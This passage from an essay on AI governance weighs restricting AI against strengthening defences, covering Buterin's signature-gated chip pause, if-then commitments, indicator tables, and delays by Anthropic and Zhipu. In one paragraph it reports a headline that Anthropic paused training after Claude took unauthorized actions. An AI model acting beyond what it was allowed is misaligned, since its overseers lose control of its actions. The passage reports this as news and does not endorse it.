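- Governments should watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret.

They also agreed that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders learn how to use it. If AI proves governable, audit and disclosure rules will show regulators where to set limits. If it doesn't, the same rules will burden the companies that obey them and reveal little about the rest, though defenders may still learn from them what is coming.

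Most of this agreement is about finding out what is happening, and it doesn't settle when anyone should stop. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan from the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", says the biggest disagreement is over whether AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, December 2026) called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. These measures would address harms nobody has yet seen, so Kapoor and Narayanan would demand a very strong justification for them.

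The longer-term plans overlap a little more. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's July proposal, which would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the plan relies on a verified deal between the United States and China and tries to keep the process reversible. Kapoor and Narayanan also want to spread power, but without waiting for a deal. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people can't build institutions for living with AI unless rival states keep their relations stable enough.

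### A soft pause for AI chips

A government that doesn't want to stop AI today might still want the power to stop it later. Buterin proposes a way to build that power, for use if liability rules aren't enough:

1. Manufacturers fit every industrial AI chip with a trusted component that can stop it from running. Consumer laptops don't get one.
2. Each week, three major international bodies each publish a digital signature, which only the holder of that body's secret key can produce.
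3. A chip that receives all three signatures can run for another week.
4. If AI begins to look dangerous enough, the bodies withhold their signatures and the chips stop.

Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

The signatures would be the same for every chip, so the bodies couldn't switch off one data centre and leave another running. Buterin chose this design because he thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules. The design would also be fairer than export controls, which he criticises for trusting one side and not the other.

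He says little about who would hold the keys, except that at least one of the three bodies should have no military ties. Because chips would need all three signatures, any one body could stop them. This helps if the other two are complacent, but it also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each body had a one in a thousand chance of failing to sign in any week, perhaps because of a cyberattack or a legal dispute, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be about 14 per cent. Requiring only two signatures would reduce that chance to about one in 6,400, but then no single body could order a pause.

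Buterin expects the mere existence of this power to do developers little harm. The all-or-nothing design should discourage casual use, because a body can't stop its rivals' chips without stopping its friends' too. But a body could threaten to withhold its signature to win an unrelated dispute. The June directive is a worrying precedent, because the US government used an existing export power on thin evidence three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The bodies should publish the conditions for a pause before anyone installs the first chip. Manufacturers could also design the chips to restart after two years, so that a pause couldn't become permanent by default.

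The power would also take years to build. If all new industrial chips carried the component and the world's stock doubled every year, chips without it would still make up about 12 per cent of the stock after three years. They wouldn't fall below 1 per cent until the seventh year. Governments would therefore have to start long before they knew whether they needed a pause.

If AI proves governable, the soft pause would require some engineering and regular inspections and would risk accidental or abusive shutdowns, but it could delay a dangerous system at a critical moment. If some countries make chips without the component, a pause would stop only the companies that obey the rules. Consumer hardware eventually catches up, so the soft pause is much better suited to restricting frontier systems than to containing what today's models can already do.

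### If-then commitments

A company or government can also agree on a restriction in advance and impose it only if a test shows it is needed. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky called such promises "if-then commitments". A complete commitment specifies a capability, a test for it, the restriction that follows, and the condition for lifting that restriction. For example, if a trial shows that a model substantially helps novices make a known pathogen, the developer could refuse biology questions from unverified users until it has added safeguards that outside testers have tried and failed to bypass.

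People who disagree about AI's future can accept the same commitment to pause if a condition is met, because they disagree about whether it ever will be. In June Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI. The Internet Governance Project replied in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) that its published research challenges the idea that self-improving software will become an autonomous, all-powerful system. If the project is right, a pause that depends on such a system appearing should never be triggered.

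False alarms are the main drawback if AI proves governable. Suppose 10 out of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. Developers would restrict nine dangerous models and nine safe ones, and would miss one dangerous model. A second test of the flagged models would remove many false alarms, but it would take time and might clear a few dangerous models.

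If AI can't be governed, the commitment binds only the developers who made it, and defenders may end up with weaker tools than attackers. An exit clause could lift the restriction once an equally capable model is freely available, but then one careless developer could free all the others from their commitment by releasing such a model.

Such commitments have an uneven record. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that some companies had robust safety procedures while others had hardly any. Meta had published the weights of its most advanced models without publicly assessing them against its own framework, which didn't require it to do so.

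Anthropic has since imposed conditions on itself that took engineers away from product work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job. But Anthropic chose those criteria itself. Outsiders can more easily trust a commitment if the company publishes its conditions beforehand and somebody else checks whether it has met them.

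CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic now gives outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, employee-like access to its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposes making such evaluators part of a federal law. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he would also block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

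Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but expects disputes over individual cases because the science of risk assessment is immature. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei is open to such caps but prefers conditional blocks because they reward companies for making their technology safer. A cap could be useful while risk tests are poor, and regulators could loosen it as the tests improve.

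Competition makes any of these promises harder to keep. Each company may prefer that everyone slow down, yet gain most by continuing while the others stop. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's view that a credible slowdown needs several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped. Anthropic added that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos. Even a well-written commitment may therefore fail if the companies that made it can't check on one another.

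### Indicators that should change the verdict

Governments could agree in advance which evidence would lead them to tighten or loosen restrictions on AI. Three measurements would be especially useful for deciding how much to restrict hacking capabilities. The thresholds below are proposals, and a government with better data should adjust them.

| Indicator | Reading in 2026 | Reason to rely more on restriction | Reason to rely less on it |
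|---|---|---|---|
| Time before an open model matches a closed one | About 4 to 7 months | Over 12 months for two model generations | Under 3 months |
| Cost of reproducing the capability | GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory to run | An attacker still needs a costly cluster two years later | It runs on an ordinary home computer |
| Speed of patching | About 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic reported had confirmed patches after nearly eight months | Delays clearly help defenders finish repairs | Users install most fixes before open models catch up |

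How far open models lag behind closed ones is the best single indicator of how long restrictions on access can hold. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI's average for general ability in 2026 was four months.

KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the model's memory requirement and calls it a brutal hurdle. Three Nvidia H100 chips would provide enough memory. They cost far more than most home users can afford, but a moderately funded criminal group could easily buy them, or rent them for even less. Regulators should also track the total cost of a completed attack, because a cheap model that fails often can cost more to use than an expensive one.

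Slow patching can be a reason to restrict AI or to defend against it, because a longer delay helps only if somebody is paying for the repairs. A government should measure both how long patching takes and how quickly it improves when the government funds it.

An official can use these readings even though they are not conclusive. Suppose an official thinks a hacking capability is as likely to be governable as not, and that a lag of more than a year is three times as likely if the capability is governable. Seeing such a lag should raise the probability that it is governable to 75 per cent, just enough to justify pure restriction under the loss table discussed earlier. If the official instead saw a reading three times as likely in the ungovernable case, the probability would fall to 25 per cent, and a mix would still be the better choice under that table.

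One release can change these indicators abruptly. Zhipu reports that GLM-5.3 scored 105 on ExploitGym in two-hour runs, compared with 29 for its predecessor. Governments should therefore review the evidence after every major release, not just once a year.

Biology needs different indicators, such as the results of uplift trials and the share of DNA suppliers that screen orders. Governments shouldn't wait to count attacks, since even one could be catastrophic. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first large AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack might happen. Publishing predictions in advance makes it harder for people to treat whatever happens as proof that they were right. "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" describe different futures, and their authors said they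 were also working together on measurements that would distinguish the two early.

### Staged release and recent delays

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to its own staff first, then perhaps to outside testers, vetted defenders and ordinary customers. Publishing the weights is the last step and the only one the developer can't reverse. Each earlier stage temporarily restricts access, which is most useful when the developer or outside defenders have a particular job to finish before the next stage.

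Zhipu's delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights, from 14 to 28 August 2026, was a stage of this kind. A researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release. The delay was short but set a useful precedent.

Zhipu says it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and has trained it to reject malicious tasks, but these protections do little once an attacker has downloaded the weights. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above 10 billion dollars and offer the model to others as a service. This requirement may influence a few large companies but won't stop criminals.

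If this hacking capability was governable, Zhipu's two-week delay before publication was far too short, because publication permanently ended the chance to restrict it. If it wasn't, the delay did little harm to legitimate users and gave Firefox time for about two weekly updates. Instead of setting a fixed period, Zhipu would have done better to wait until maintainers had received reports of the high- and critical-severity flaws its models had found, which Axios reports numbered over 1,000, and had a reasonable chance to fix them.

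Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and had limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research aimed at making future models more capable.

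Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the delay will make much less difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive, since Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland gives their median estimates, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

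| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pre-training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | None given |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Fully automated AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Longer wait for each new model | About 2 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days later, for a wait of 60 days |

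The two columns use the same model to estimate different milestones, so they aren't independent evidence. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pre-training delay. The waiting periods have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Even the longer wait is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted in an earlier essay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

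That criticism is fair if the purpose is to postpone superintelligence. But the training delay was also meant to protect the weights, and six weeks could allow some useful security work. Better security would help keep AI governable if it proves to be so, and if it doesn't, Anthropic has given up little of its lead, provided the forecasters are right. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster, though one day's trading proves little.

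Outsiders still can't easily tell how much Anthropic has slowed down. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pre-training and would now use its computers for post-training. Embedded evaluators could answer that question if Anthropic let them publish how it used its computing power before, during and after the delay.

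### Where the strategies compete

In July Altman said companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Restricting AI through such a slowdown can help defence, but the two strategies still compete for some resources.

The two strategies compete for money and skilled people. A government that pays inspectors to count chips can't use the same money to pay volunteers to repair software. Skilled people may be even scarcer than money. When Anthropic moved engineers to security, its product teams stopped developing new features, some of which might have helped defenders. Governments can reduce this conflict by funding work that serves both strategies, such as testing models and sharing the results with hospitals and software makers.

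It is harder to design a secrecy policy that suits both strategies. The joint "AI 2027" and "normal technology" statement calls for information about capabilities, safety techniques and incidents to reach the public quickly, while a restrictive programme would keep research methods from rivals and thieves. Companies can often publish what a model can do without explaining how they trained it, but outside researchers may need details of a safety technique to find its faults.

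The two strategies conflict most directly over access to models. While Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, defenders who aren't among its partners must wait for its new models too. A filter strict enough to stop criminals may also block a victim investigating an attack, as happened to Hugging Face. More information about the user could help the model distinguish the two, but Kapoor and Narayanan object to giving AI systems more sensitive data and authority for this purpose. They fear that such measures would make AI systems more powerful and increase the danger the measures were meant to prevent.

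Buterin's soft pause would take computing power from defenders as well as attackers. It would stop the hosted models that find software flaws or help design vaccines, while a criminal might keep using a stolen or downloaded model on a few unlocked machines. An exemption for defenders would solve that problem but give armies and AI companies a reason to call themselves defenders. Hospitals and software makers would therefore need to prepare for a pause by keeping essential tools that can run on the little computing power left.
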